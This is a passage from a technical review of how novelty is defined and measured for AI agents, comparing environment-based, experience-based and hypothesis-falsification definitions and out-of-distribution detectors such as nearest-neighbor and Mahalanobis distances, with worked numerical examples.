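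This works only for changes that someone has written into the model. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) notes that even agents designed for POMDPs assume that the transition and observation functions follow a fixed distribution. If the door starts to require a coin, an agent that considers only three key colors will keep inferring colors. *NovelGridworlds*, an earlier benchmark from the NovelGym group, makes the same distinction and describes novelties as unknown when the designers wrote the algorithm. Kejriwal and colleagues similarly describe changes as "structurally unexpected".

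Whether a definition that compares two environments counts a change as novelty depends on where the designer put the parameter. Changing the key's color produces a new MDP if the color is in $T$, but not if it is in the state. T-SAL has a milder version of this problem. Its CartPole example stores the force of a push as a variable, so making pushes stronger takes a T-transformation. If the force were a fixed number in the description of the push, the same change would take R-transformations.

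The framework of Boult and colleagues gives a clearer answer because it defines novelty relative to the record, not anyone's model. If every world in the record had a horizontal force near 0, a force of 5 can be a world novelty even for an agent whose designer allowed for it. If the agent trained with forces from −10 to 10, the same force is probably not novel. So an agent can handle a world novelty as a hidden variable.

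Recent training methods make such cases more common. *AutoEnv* automatically generates varied environments from distributions over transitions, observations and rewards. An agent trained on enough of them could treat an unfamiliar world as another draw from the same distribution. This gives evaluators another reason to keep the changes secret, as SAIL-ON did, because a trial might otherwise measure only how well the agent infers which known possibility it faces.

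## Defining novelty by a test or by a list of changes

Molineaux and colleagues offer T-SAL as a theory of the kind that Pat Langley had called for. Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) proposed describing environments systematically and defining novelties as transformations of that description. Boult and colleagues cite this proposal as an example of a generative theory, and argue that every such theory must be incomplete. Their framework instead supports implicit theories, which provide a test for novelty but no procedure for producing it.

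### Langley's description of environments

Langley's main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that works near the surface of coastal waters. In a new region it may meet unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers, or a volcanic vent whose chemicals degrade its batteries. The description of its environment has four parts:

| Part | What it covers | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Space and time | The dimensions of the space, and quantities that vary across it, such as salinity | The currents reverse |
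| Structures | Physical objects and their categories, and the contents of agents' memories | A new species of predator appears |
| Processes | Motion, chemical reactions, the effects of actions, and perception | The sonar develops a blind spot |
| Constraints | Physical laws, and agents' goals and social norms | A reaction starts at a lower temperature |

Langley offers these as broad outlines and writes that a full theory would need a formalism for the transformations. Because the outline includes perception among the processes, it covers changes in what an agent observes, such as a blind spot, which T-SAL cannot express.

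Langley chose transformations partly because an agent needs them too. If learning is a search through possible models of the world, it requires operations that turn one model into another. Suppose the vehicle keeps veering to the right. The agent could add either a cross current or a misaligned propeller to its model and check which version better predicts its next readings. A dissimilarity test could show that the veering is new, but it would not supply either explanation.

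The description also suggests hypotheses. Langley expects agents to recover more easily from changes to objects and their attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Another hypothesis is that global changes, such as thicker water everywhere, do more damage than local ones but allow faster recovery, because they affect many behaviors and so give the agent more data.

### The argument that any list is incomplete

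Boult and colleagues state their argument in one sentence. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A generative theory defines novelties as the results of applying specified transformations to specified worlds and states.
2. These worlds, states and transformations form an enumerable set, meaning that some procedure could list them one by one.
3. An enumerable set is by definition a closed world.
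4. An open world can contain novelties that lie outside any closed world.
5. Every generative theory therefore leaves out some novelties.

They compare an implicit theory to a shape defined by an equation $f(x, y) = 0$. For example, a circle of radius 5 centered at the origin has the equation $x^2 + y^2 - 25 = 0$. The point (3, 4) gives 9 + 16 − 25 = 0, so it is on the circle, while (4, 4) gives 7, so it is not. The equation determines whether any point is on the circle, even if no one has a procedure for drawing it.

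Finite rules can generate an infinite set, but this objection fails because Boult and colleagues need only an enumerable set, not a finite one. An infinite set can still have gaps. For example, a rule for the circle could start at (5, 0) and keep turning by the angle that leads to (3, 4). The next point is (−1.4, 4.8), and the rule never returns to a point it has already produced. The equation accepts the point midway along the arc from (5, 0) to (0, 5), whose coordinates are both $5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.54. The rule never produces that point, because it only produces points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, and $5/\sqrt{2}$ is neither.

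The second premise is easier to dispute. The formula $(5\cos t,\ 5\sin t)$ produces the whole circle if $t$ can be any real number. It is a generative procedure, but its results are not enumerable, because no procedure can list all the real numbers one by one. The same can be true of Langley's transformations, since the speed of a current can change by any amount.

A language like T-SAL can never name every possible speed, because written descriptions are always enumerable, but this hardly matters once there is a novelty threshold. The turning rule comes arbitrarily close to the point it misses. Similarly, a list of forces written in decimals may omit exactly $\pi$, but it can include 3.1416, and few tasks would need a threshold fine enough to separate the two.

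The gaps that matter come from the vocabulary. T-SAL can generate infinitely many environments, but none in which only the sensor has changed. The conclusion is therefore correct for T-SAL, but for a different reason from the one in the argument.

### The same problem for a test

An implicit theory also depends on a vocabulary, because a designer has to specify the set of allowed world states before applying any test. Boult and colleagues even permit this set to be finite. At the cat flap, a world state is a height and a color. If the neighbors get a gray cat that is 25 cm tall, its world state is (25, 0), the same as the household cat's. The dissimilarity is 0, so the neighbors' cat is not a world novelty.

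Once the world states are fixed, the test can also be used to list every novelty. Suppose heights and colors both run from 0 to 100 in steps of 1, which gives 10,201 world states. With the gray cat and the dog in the record, a program that tests each state in turn would list 9,859 novelties. If an enumerable set is a closed world, then this set of novelties is one too, and the third premise also counts against the implicit theory.

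A designer who learns of the gray stranger can add a dimension, such as a microchip number, and get a better theory. Boult and colleagues could cite this flexibility in defense of their framework, but someone with a list of changes can add an entry just as easily. The test still has the advantage of covering, within the chosen dimensions, cases that nobody thought of. A list that contains only "a new cat" and "a new dog" has no entry for a fox, whereas the test classifies the fox as novel from its height and color.

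"Closed" can also mean that the agent's designers know what to expect. According to Holder and colleagues, the novelties in SAIL-ON were meant to be ones that neither the agent nor its designer could know in advance. An enumerable set can come close to this if it is secret and very large. Scheirer recommends a set of potential novelties so large that nobody could program most of them by hand. The largest domain that Dannenhauer and colleagues analyzed would have about 2.5 trillion sequences of two changes if there were as many options for the second change as for the first.

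Size and secrecy help less if the designers know the vocabulary. They could give their agent the evaluator's transformations to search through, as Langley's view of learning suggests. This would give the agent an advantage in the test that would not carry over to the ocean.

Many experiments do not need a complete list. A researcher comparing changes in structures with changes in processes needs only a reasonable sample of each, and a list shows what the sample represents. A test provides nothing to sample unless it is paired with a generator. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a set of physical reasoning tasks, adds that categories of novelty help evaluators cover a large range.

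Completeness matters more to someone who wants to claim that an agent is ready for the open world, because success on every listed change is only weak evidence about how the agent will handle unlisted ones. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they write that true open-world tasks are those nobody has yet considered, even in simulation. But the argument of Boult and colleagues does not rule out generative theories that are not presented as complete, such as Langley's, and they accept that a constructive model can be consistent with their own definition.

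### Comparing two agents

Molineaux and colleagues object that if novelty is defined by experience, two agents can be compared on the "same" novelty only if their prior experiences are identical.

Suppose two CartPole agents trained with different horizontal forces, A with forces from −1 to 1 and B with forces from −4 to 4. Dissimilarity is the difference in force, and the threshold for novelty is 3. The evaluator introduces a force of 5. This is 4 away from the nearest force in A's training and 1 away from the nearest in B's, so it is novel for A but not for B. If B does better, the result does not show that B handles novelty better.

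Molineaux and colleagues also object that definitions based on the agent's perspective prevent comparisons between agents that represent the world differently. The objection applies to agent novelty and to Goel and colleagues' definition, in which something is novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it or cannot derive it from its knowledge. It does not apply to world novelty, which compares world states without using the agent's representation.

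Even for world novelty, requiring the agents to have identical experience is too strong. A force of 8 is 7 away from A's experience and 4 away from B's, so it is novel for both. Since the experience tensor is external to the agents, an evaluator can also pool their records. If both agents have the same threshold and the dissimilarity function does not depend on the record, a state is novel relative to the pooled record exactly when it is novel for each agent.

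Pooling has a cost, which is that fewer changes remain usable as tests:

| Horizontal force | Novel for A | Novel for B | Can a better policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | No, because it exceeds the push of 10 |

Only the force of 8 allows a useful comparison, and even that is further from A's experience than from B's. Adding a third agent trained with forces from −6 to 6 would rule out the force of 8 as well.

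The alternative is to give every agent the same experience. Holder and colleagues explain that evaluators in SAIL-ON's trials assumed that agents had already learned from non-novel instances, and the baseline agent trained on the same kind of data. But agents that act influence what they experience. In the same CartPole world, a skillful agent may keep the pole nearly upright throughout training, while a clumsy one often lets it lean. A single record for both would have to include everything the old environment could produce, even states that neither agent reached. The record would then describe an environment instead of anyone's experience, and novelty would be close to Molineaux and colleagues' definition, a difference between two environments.

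A shared record can also misrepresent what an agent knows. Suppose the flap's software uses a vision model trained on millions of internet pictures. The official record may contain only the gray cat and the dog, but the model has probably processed many pictures of foxes. Scheirer advises evaluators to describe clearly everything they consider known, and warns that this can be especially difficult in perceptual domains.

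The problem remains if the definition leaves out experience. Under Molineaux and colleagues' definition, A and B undergo the same transformation when the force becomes 5, so the comparison is legitimate, but B may do better only because it trained with similar forces. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for differences between agents and comparing each one with an agent of similar capabilities that was not built to handle novelty.

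### Whether the approaches can be combined

Scheirer lists as an open question whether a single theory can reconcile environmental and agent-centric novelty. He associates the environmental view with Langley and the agent-centric view with the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who saw novelty as the perception of things new to the observer.

Some existing definitions combine a test with a list of changes. Dannenhauer and colleagues define a novelty as an old environment, a new environment and an agent. They ignore what the agent knows, but a change to the observation function alone counts only if it can alter that agent's observations. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines a novelty as a set of new entities, predicates, states and operators that the agent cannot derive from its knowledge or past experience. It also assumes that the novelty makes the agent's plan fail. This excludes helpful novelties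 such as NovelGym's chest of ingredients, because the old plan still works when the chest is added.

An experiment can easily combine the approaches. A list of transformations produces candidate environments, a dissimilarity test compares them with the record of experience, and a check for regret removes those in which no agent could do better. The table of forces follows this procedure. Dannenhauer and colleagues also generate changes and then filter them, but without such a record.

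A single definition is harder to give because each approach counts cases that the other does not. Suppose gravity in CartPole rises in May and returns to its old value in June. The return is a transformation of the May environment, but it is not a world novelty, because the old value is already in the record. A local fox's first visit to the cat flap is a world novelty, even though the environment works exactly as it did before.

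A definition that required both a transformation and a distance from experience would exclude the fox, the kind of visitor the household most wants to detect. A definition that required only one of the two would include the return of normal gravity, which an agent could handle by going back to its old model. Goel and colleagues avoid the choice by treating "transformation" and "novelty" as separate terms.

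Using separate words for the two ideas settles the terminology, but a unified theory would also have to connect them. It would have to use a transformation and an agent's experience to predict how much the agent will lose. No one can yet do this reliably. Even in CartPole, dissimilarity alone did not predict regret, and Holder and colleagues report that researchers in SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

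## Measuring dissimilarity in learned representations

The cat flap's observation dissimilarity was a difference in height, which is easy to calculate. If a camera replaces the height sensor, nobody can write down a formula for how much a picture of a fox differs from a picture of the gray cat. Comparing pixels helps little, because most of them change when the same cat stands in a different spot. Working systems therefore replace the unknown $D_{o,\mathcal{T}}$ with a distance between feature vectors, also called embeddings, which a trained network called the encoder computes from the pictures. This approach relies on the assumption that similar things have embeddings that are close together.

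### Distance to the nearest examples

Let $\phi(x)$ be the embedding of a picture $x$. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale each embedding to length 1, so that $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. They then sort the training embeddings by their distance from the new one, $z^*$, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

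The system rejects the picture if $r_k$ is above a threshold. When $k = 1$, this test has the same form as the one for observation novelty, with the training set as the record. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. A larger $k$ makes the system less sensitive to a single mislabeled training picture, but it also requires more examples before something stops being novel. With $k = 50$, the record has to contain about 50 raccoons, rather than one, before the next raccoon is no longer novel.

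Setting the threshold requires only known data. The procedure in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) is to calculate $r_k$ for $n$ reference pictures, sort the results, and take the value at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of known pictures the designer is willing to reject. Pictures held out of training are a safer reference set, since an encoder may place its training pictures closer together than new ones.

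Suppose the flap's encoder returns two numbers, and the flap has stored three pictures of the gray cat, with embeddings (6, 8), (7, 7) and (8, 6). A visitor's picture has the embedding (4.8, 6.4). Its distances from the stored embeddings are 2.00, 2.28 and 3.22, so the minimum distance is 2.00.

Five held-out pictures of the gray cat lie at (7.5, 7), (6, 9), (8, 5), (6, 9.5) and (11, 6). Their distances from the nearest stored picture are 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 3. The 80th percentile is the fourth of these, 1.5, so the visitor is novel. Other choices give a different verdict:

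| Embeddings | Percentile | Visitor's distance | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80th | 2.00 | 1.5 | Novel |
| Unchanged | 100th | 2.00 | 3 | Not novel |
| Second number multiplied by 10 | 80th | 5.12 | 10 | Not novel |
| Scaled to length 1 | 80th | 0 | 0.085 | Not novel |

In the last row, the visitor's embedding points in the same direction as (6, 8) and differs only in length, which the scaling removes. The numbers in an embedding have no natural units, so the embeddings alone don't determine which row is right.

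### Distances that account for spread

The Mahalanobis distance solves the problem in the third row by measuring each difference relative to how much the known data vary. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual method. It calculates the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each known class $c$ and a single covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

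where $N$ is the number of training pictures and $y_i$ is the class of picture $i$. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$d(x) = \min_c\ (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The three stored cats are too few for this, because they lie on a straight line and their covariance matrix has no inverse. Suppose many more pictures give a mean of (7, 7), with variances of 4 and 0.25 and no correlation. The visitor's score is then $2.2^2/4 + 0.6^2/0.25 = 2.65$. Multiplying the second number in every embedding by 10 multiplies both its squared difference from the mean and its variance by 100, so the score stays the same, but scaling each embedding to length 1 still changes it.

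The Mahalanobis method assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, but Sun and colleagues found that this did not hold for their embeddings. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with the nearest-neighbor distance on one network trained on CIFAR-10, using thresholds that accepted 95 percent of known images. On average over five other datasets, the nearest-neighbor distance accepted 29.2 percent of the unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.9 percent, although the Mahalanobis distance did much better on pictures of house numbers. With an encoder trained to pull images of the same class together, the nearest-neighbor figure fell to 11.1 percent, a drop about twice as large as the one from changing the distance.

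A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better encoder for detecting novelty. Müller and Hein used the Mahalanobis distance to test two networks on pictures of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network with 87.1 percent classification accuracy accepted 58.2 percent of these pictures as known, while the one with 84.5 percent accuracy accepted 31.3 percent. The first network's embeddings varied greatly in length, and short ones got low novelty scores whether or not the picture was familiar. Even plain black images often pass as known for this reason. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models, although it hid the visitor in the cat flap example.

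Extreme-value models take a different approach and compare a new distance with the largest distances in the known data. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* describes a common version. For each class, the designer ranks the members by distance from the class mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances:

$$F_c(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda_c)^{\kappa_c}}$$

Here $\lambda_c$ sets the scale and $\kappa_c$ the steepness. The system uses $F_c(d)$ as the probability that an input at distance $d$ does not belong to class $c$, and rejects the input if this probability is high for every class. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 4$, the probability is 0.06 at a distance of 1, 0.63 at 2 and 0.99 at 3. The visitor is 2.28 from the mean, so its probability is 0.82.

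Bendale and Boult brought extreme-value models to deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). The distribution for a class with few examples can fit badly, which distorts the rejection probabilities. The random forest paper avoids this by fitting one model for all classes.

### What the features leave out

All three methods reject inputs that are far away in feature space, but none can reject a raccoon whose embedding falls among the dogs. Training makes this likely because a network that has to separate dogs from frogs can ignore anything that does not help, such as a raccoon's mask. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, points out that distinguishing $k$ classes takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits per picture, or 3 bits for eight classes.

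A detector can also fail because it makes poor use of good features. To separate the two causes, Garrepalli trained an "oracle", a classifier that receives only the embeddings but learns from labeled examples of the unknown classes. If even the oracle fails, the information is probably missing from the embeddings. Garrepalli measured performance with AUROC, the ranking score that Lee and Kang also used, where guessing scores 0.5. The experiments split CIFAR-10 into 6 known and 4 unknown classes, and CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown.

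| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, based on neighbor distances | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Best ordinary score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, same features | 0.905 | 0.803 |
| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, the features contained a lot of information that the ordinary scores missed, and training on only six classes had lost some more. On CIFAR-100, even an encoder trained on every class left the oracle at 0.822, though these networks were weak classifiers, with under 60 percent accuracy. Garrepalli concludes that researchers should concentrate on better scores. But the oracle was trained on the same unknown classes that appeared in the test, so it had learned which differences to use. A detector without such examples may have no way to use that information.

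Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, train the encoder on examples of this kind to separate known classes from half of the unknown ones. They reach an AUROC of 0.975 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.748 for a well-trained ordinary classifier. But by their definitions, the test set also includes the unknown classes used in training, which is the flaw that Lee and Kang measured in similar detectors. Brignac and Mahalanobis's rule also accepts anything far enough from the average sample unknown, so it can accept an input that is far from everything, the kind of error that open space risk is meant to penalize.

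### The familiarity hypothesis

The best ordinary score in Garrepalli's experiments, the highest logit, was also one of the simplest. A logit is the network's score for a class $k$, calculated as a weighted sum of its features, $\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk} z_j$. The detector treats a low highest logit as a sign of novelty. Oddly, this works much better than distances between the same features.

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed an explanation called the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that such detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. Under this hypothesis, a network never trained on elephants gives an elephant a low score because the elephant's head activates few of the features the network has learned, and the trunk and tusks contribute nothing to the score.

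Part of the evidence comes from a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes activated about six. Most of the novel images therefore lay near the center of feature space, with the known classes around them. Outlier detectors failed because the novel images were not outliers.

In a more direct test, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs in which the outline of each object was known. They blurred the object and left the background sharp, so any feature that changed had to depend at least partly on the object. In 857 images of unknown classes, nearly all of the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its class score.

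They also tested three predictions. The first was that the highest logit should detect novelty better than the Mahalanobis distance, and on CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.597. The second was that hiding a familiar object should make it seem novel, and blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. The third was that training on 80 extra classes should help, and it raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886 on CIFAR-100. The last result is weak support, because almost any theory of novelty detection would predict that more varied training gives better features.

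If the hypothesis is right, these detectors will tend to miss objects that have all the familiar features of a known class plus a new one. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings, which an elephant classifier will still accept. Suppose the features are trunk, ears and wings, and their weights for the elephant class are 2, 1 and 0. An ordinary elephant at (3, 2, 0) and a winged one at (3, 2, 4) both score 8. The distance between them is 4, so a distance-based detector could detect the wings. But if the network never learned a feature for wings, both animals have the embedding (3, 2) and the distance is 0.

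Later work supports the hypothesis in part, and it seems to describe some networks well, but not all. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently accepts unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. Müller and Hein dispute the general claim that unfamiliar images have shorter embeddings, and note that earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks with very long training. However, many unfamiliar images did have short embeddings in their network with the 58.2 percent error, which is why the Mahalanobis distance accepted them.

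### Features from foundation models

Dietterich concludes that detecting novelty requires distances or a model of how features occur together, and that both need better features. He proposes getting these features from foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied datasets. A network trained on pictures of many kinds of wings should have a feature for wings, even if no elephant in its training data had them.

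*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data and four sets of unfamiliar images. The thresholds accepted 95 percent of known images. Nearest-neighbor distance on features from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, accepted an average of 28.3 percent of the unfamiliar images. A method based on CLIP, which matches images with text, accepted 42.7 percent. The DINOv2 rate ranged from 5.7 percent for nature photographs to 43.3 percent for one set of scenes, where the CLIP method did slightly better. The two methods used different scores as well as different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

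Unfamiliar images that resemble the known ones are still hard to detect. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features had an AUROC of 0.957 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, 0.830 when they came from CIFAR-100, and 0.483, slightly worse than guessing, when they came from CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the last result to overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain vehicles and animals. It is also doubtful whether a detector should call an object novel if both sets contain that kind of object.

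The same paper found that nearest-neighbor distance on DINOv2 features is unreliable for detecting corrupted images, because the model gives a corrupted image nearly the same features as a clean one. This helps when the task is to name the animal, since noise should then have a dissimilarity close to zero, but it discards the evidence needed to notice that the camera is failing. A general-purpose encoder therefore still builds in a choice about which differences matter, and the framework makes that choice depend on the task.

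Text embeddings raise a similar question of how to combine distances. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measures the novelty of an AI agent's attempts at machine-learning tasks by comparing each attempt's embedding with those of earlier attempts. It tests the distance to the nearest earlier attempt, the distance to the average embedding, the average distance to all earlier attempts, and a penalty based on the number of similar earlier attempts. The last measure misrepresents novelty, because an attempt with many connections to earlier work can combine that work creatively.

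### Whether the encoder belongs to the agent

Boult and colleagues place the perceptual operator outside the agent, but many agents train their own encoders. A raccoon that the encoder confuses with a dog is imperceptible if the encoder counts as part of the operator, and ignored if it counts as part of the agent. Training complicates this further because it changes the encoder.

Suppose the record contains only dogs, and the agent rejects any input whose encoded value differs from the recorded values by more than 1. An encoder gives both dogs and raccoons the value 5. After retraining, it gives dogs 2 and raccoons 9, and the system encodes its old dog pictures again.

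| Where the encoder belongs | Raccoon before retraining | Raccoon after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual operator | Imperceptible and ignored | Unanimous |
| Agent | Ignored | Unanimous |

In the first row, the raccoon becomes an observation novelty even though the animal, the camera and the record have not changed. The framework allows this because the operator can change with time. But the same picture would then be an observation novelty for one agent and not for another with the same camera. In the second row, the raccoon is an observation novelty throughout, and retraining only corrects the agent's mistake. The second row is the better description if the agent trains the encoder. A frozen encoder that the agent cannot change fits more naturally in the operator.

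The drawback of the second choice is that someone still has to define the dissimilarity of two pictures. An evaluator could use a separate frozen encoder for this. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) does something similar when it uses CLIP to grade how close each set of unfamiliar images is to the known classes. One of its measures is

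$$d(z') = 1 - \max_c\ z'^\top \mu_c$$

where $z'$ is the CLIP embedding of an unfamiliar image and $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$. Such a measure gives every agent the same verdict, although it inherits whatever CLIP leaves out.

Retraining can also make familiar things look new. If the system keeps its old embeddings but discards the pictures, it compares a familiar dog's new value of 2 with the stored value of 5 and rejects the dog. This is a faux novelty, like the dog that was no longer in the cat flap's memory.

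A further risk is that an agent's own training may determine how far apart things are. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that uses distances between encoded states to reward itself for exploring. One term in its training penalizes the encoder when two consecutive states are more than a distance $\omega$ apart:

$$L = \max\big(\lVert e(s_1) - e(s_2)\rVert - \omega,\ 0\big)$$

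This is sensible for exploration, where the distances only have to guide the agent, but it would be circular as a standard for judging the agent. An encoder that mapped every state to the same point would make this penalty zero, and no state would ever count as novel.

### Comparing programs instead of examples

Novelty can be measured by prediction error as well as by distance from known examples. Suppose an agent has the data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and has worked out that $y = x^2$. The point (10, 100) is about 96 away from the nearest example, but the agent's model predicts it exactly. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-creativity* (2018) uses a parabola in this way to contrast the two measures.

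Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, takes up the second idea and asks how much an agent's program would have to change. Alspector, who is also a coauthor of the framework, wanted a measure that could predict how difficult a novelty is to adapt to. The starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(s)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string $s$. $K(s \mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when given $t$. The ideal measure of difficulty is then

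$$\frac{K(\text{new program} \mid \text{old program})}{K(\text{new program})}$$

The old program is the best one the agent could have learned before the novelty, and the new one is the shortest that performs well enough afterwards. The ratio is near 0 if the old program needs little editing and near 1 if it is no help.

No procedure can calculate $K$ for every string. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run forever without anyone being able to tell that they will. Alspector therefore replaces $K$ with the length of a compressed description, such as a compressed knowledge graph or a neural network with its weights stored at low precision. The result is the representation edit distance (RED), which in its simplest form is

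$$\text{RED} = \frac{C_{\text{post}} - C_{\text{pre}}}{C_{\text{post}}}$$

where $C_{\text{pre}}$ and $C_{\text{post}}$ are the compressed lengths before and after. If a program grows from 100 to 125 bytes, RED is 25/125 = 0.2.

The ideal measure works better than the framework's dissimilarity did for one of the CartPole changes. When the pushes become stronger, the old program still keeps the pole upright and needs almost no editing, so the difficulty is close to 0.

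The simple formula can miss changes that matter. If the blue key starts to open the door instead of the yellow one, the program changes by one word and its length hardly changes, so RED is about 0 although the old program fails every time. Alspector also describes a compression distance that avoids this problem. If $a$ and $b$ are the compressed lengths of the two programs, with $a$ no larger than $b$, and $c$ is the compressed length of the two joined together, the distance is $(c - a)/b$. For example, if each program compresses to 100 bytes and the pair to 104, the distance is 0.04. Neural networks are harder to compare this way because two networks can behave identically but have their neurons in a different order, which makes their weights look unrelated.

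Even the ideal measure would not fully capture difficulty, because a short edit can be hard to find. If a lock gets a new six-digit code, the agent's program changes by only about 20 bits, but an agent that has to guess may need up to a million tries. Alspector's paper contains no experiments, and Scheirer wrote in 2024 that the measure still needed good approximations.

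## Novelty as the failure of every known hypothesis

An agent that has worked out $y = x^2$ can test a new point by checking whether the rule predicts it, however far the point lies from earlier ones. If every rule the agent knows fails, something is new. In their 2025 paper, Prijatelj and colleagues base their definition of novelty on this idea and study how many observations an agent needs to conclude that something is novel.

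### From three spaces to one unit

They first replace the three spaces of Boult and colleagues with copies of one unit. Each copy consists of a measurable space of possible states, a dissimilarity measure and a sequence of past observations. Functions link the units, much as the perceptual operator links the world to the observations. The simplest system has only two units, a world and a predictor, and loses no information between them.

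The definition treats dissimilarity as a mathematical measure, a function that assigns each set a size and adds the sizes of sets that don't overlap. A measure can't compare states. If the dissimilarity of two states were the size of the set containing just those two, then the dissimilarity of a state from itself would be the size of the set containing only that state. That size has to be 0, so the dissimilarity of any two states would also be 0. A designer therefore needs two functions, one to compare states and one to measure the size of sets.

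An event $x$ is novel at time $t$ if it is not in $X_t$, the set of known events. The indicator function $\mathbf{1}(X_t, x)$ returns 0 for novel events and 1 for known ones. Unlike the experience tensor, the known set can include prior knowledge. If the flap's designer programs in a description of foxes, the first fox counts as known even though the record of past states contains no fox.

### Ruling out known strings

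To show that $x$ is not in the known set, an agent has to rule out every member. Prijatelj and colleagues call this exhaustive falsification and demonstrate it with an algorithm for binary strings. The algorithm sorts the known strings and reads the new one one bit at a time, dropping the known strings that no longer match.

Suppose the known strings are 000, 011 and 101, and the new string is 110. The first bit, 1, rules out 000 and 011. The second bit, also 1, rules out 101, which begins with 10. No candidates remain, so the string is novel after two bits, whatever the third bit is. Other strings take longer:

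| New string | Candidates after 1 bit | After 2 bits | After 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 101 | None, so it is novel | |
| 100 | 101 | 101 | None, so it is novel |
| 101 | 101 | 101 | 101, so it is known |

The published pseudocode wrongly reports that 100 matches 101. It checks whether a candidate is too large only after skipping a smaller one, and at the third bit of 100 there is no smaller one to skip. Checking after every bit fixes this.

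Requiring an exact match is the strictest standard. The general definition allows an error $\epsilon_D$, and rules out a known string only if its dissimilarity from the new one is greater than $\epsilon_D$. One measure of dissimilarity is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. With this measure and $\epsilon_D = 1$, 110 is the only novel three-bit string, because each of the other four unknown strings is one bit away from a known one.

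This version contains the 2021 definition of world novelty as the special case in which the known strings are the recorded world states and $\epsilon_D$ is the novelty threshold. Every recorded state is beyond the threshold exactly when the least dissimilar one is.

The new element is the count of observations. Identifying information consists of the bits that verify or falsify a hypothesis, such as the first two bits of 110, and the sample complexity is the number of observations it takes to get them. Suppose an agent knows one string of length $L$, a new string differs from it in $K$ places, and the agent compares the places in random order. The probability that it finds a difference within $i$ comparisons is

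$$1 - \binom{L-K}{i} \Big/ \binom{L}{i}$$

If the strings have 100 places and differ in 5, the probability of finding a difference is about 42 percent after 10 comparisons and 97 percent after 50. In this case, dissimilarity predicts how long detection will take.

### Verified, falsified and undetermined

After the first bit of 101, only one of the three candidates remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a tradition in which observations establish a hypothesis if it is the only one in the set that fits them. That standard assumes the true string is one of the three, so the first bit is enough to identify it. Prijatelj and colleagues don't make this assumption, so their agent has to read all three bits in case the string is 100.

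They therefore use three verdicts. A hypothesis is verified if the agent has determined that it is true, falsified if the agent has determined that it is false, and undetermined otherwise. When the new string is 100, its novelty is undetermined after two bits, and no algorithm could detect it sooner. If the agent can read only two bits, the algorithm counts the string as known. Prijatelj and colleagues suggest that returning the list of known strings that still fit would probably be better.

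One nonblack raven falsifies "all ravens are black", but no finite number of black ravens verifies it. An agent whose known hypotheses make infinitely many predictions can thus discover a novelty, but can never confirm that none will occur.

Exhaustive falsification also fails if one known hypothesis fits everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "all but finitely many swans are white", which is consistent with any finite number of black swans. An agent that includes this among its hypotheses about swan colors will never conclude that the colors are novel.

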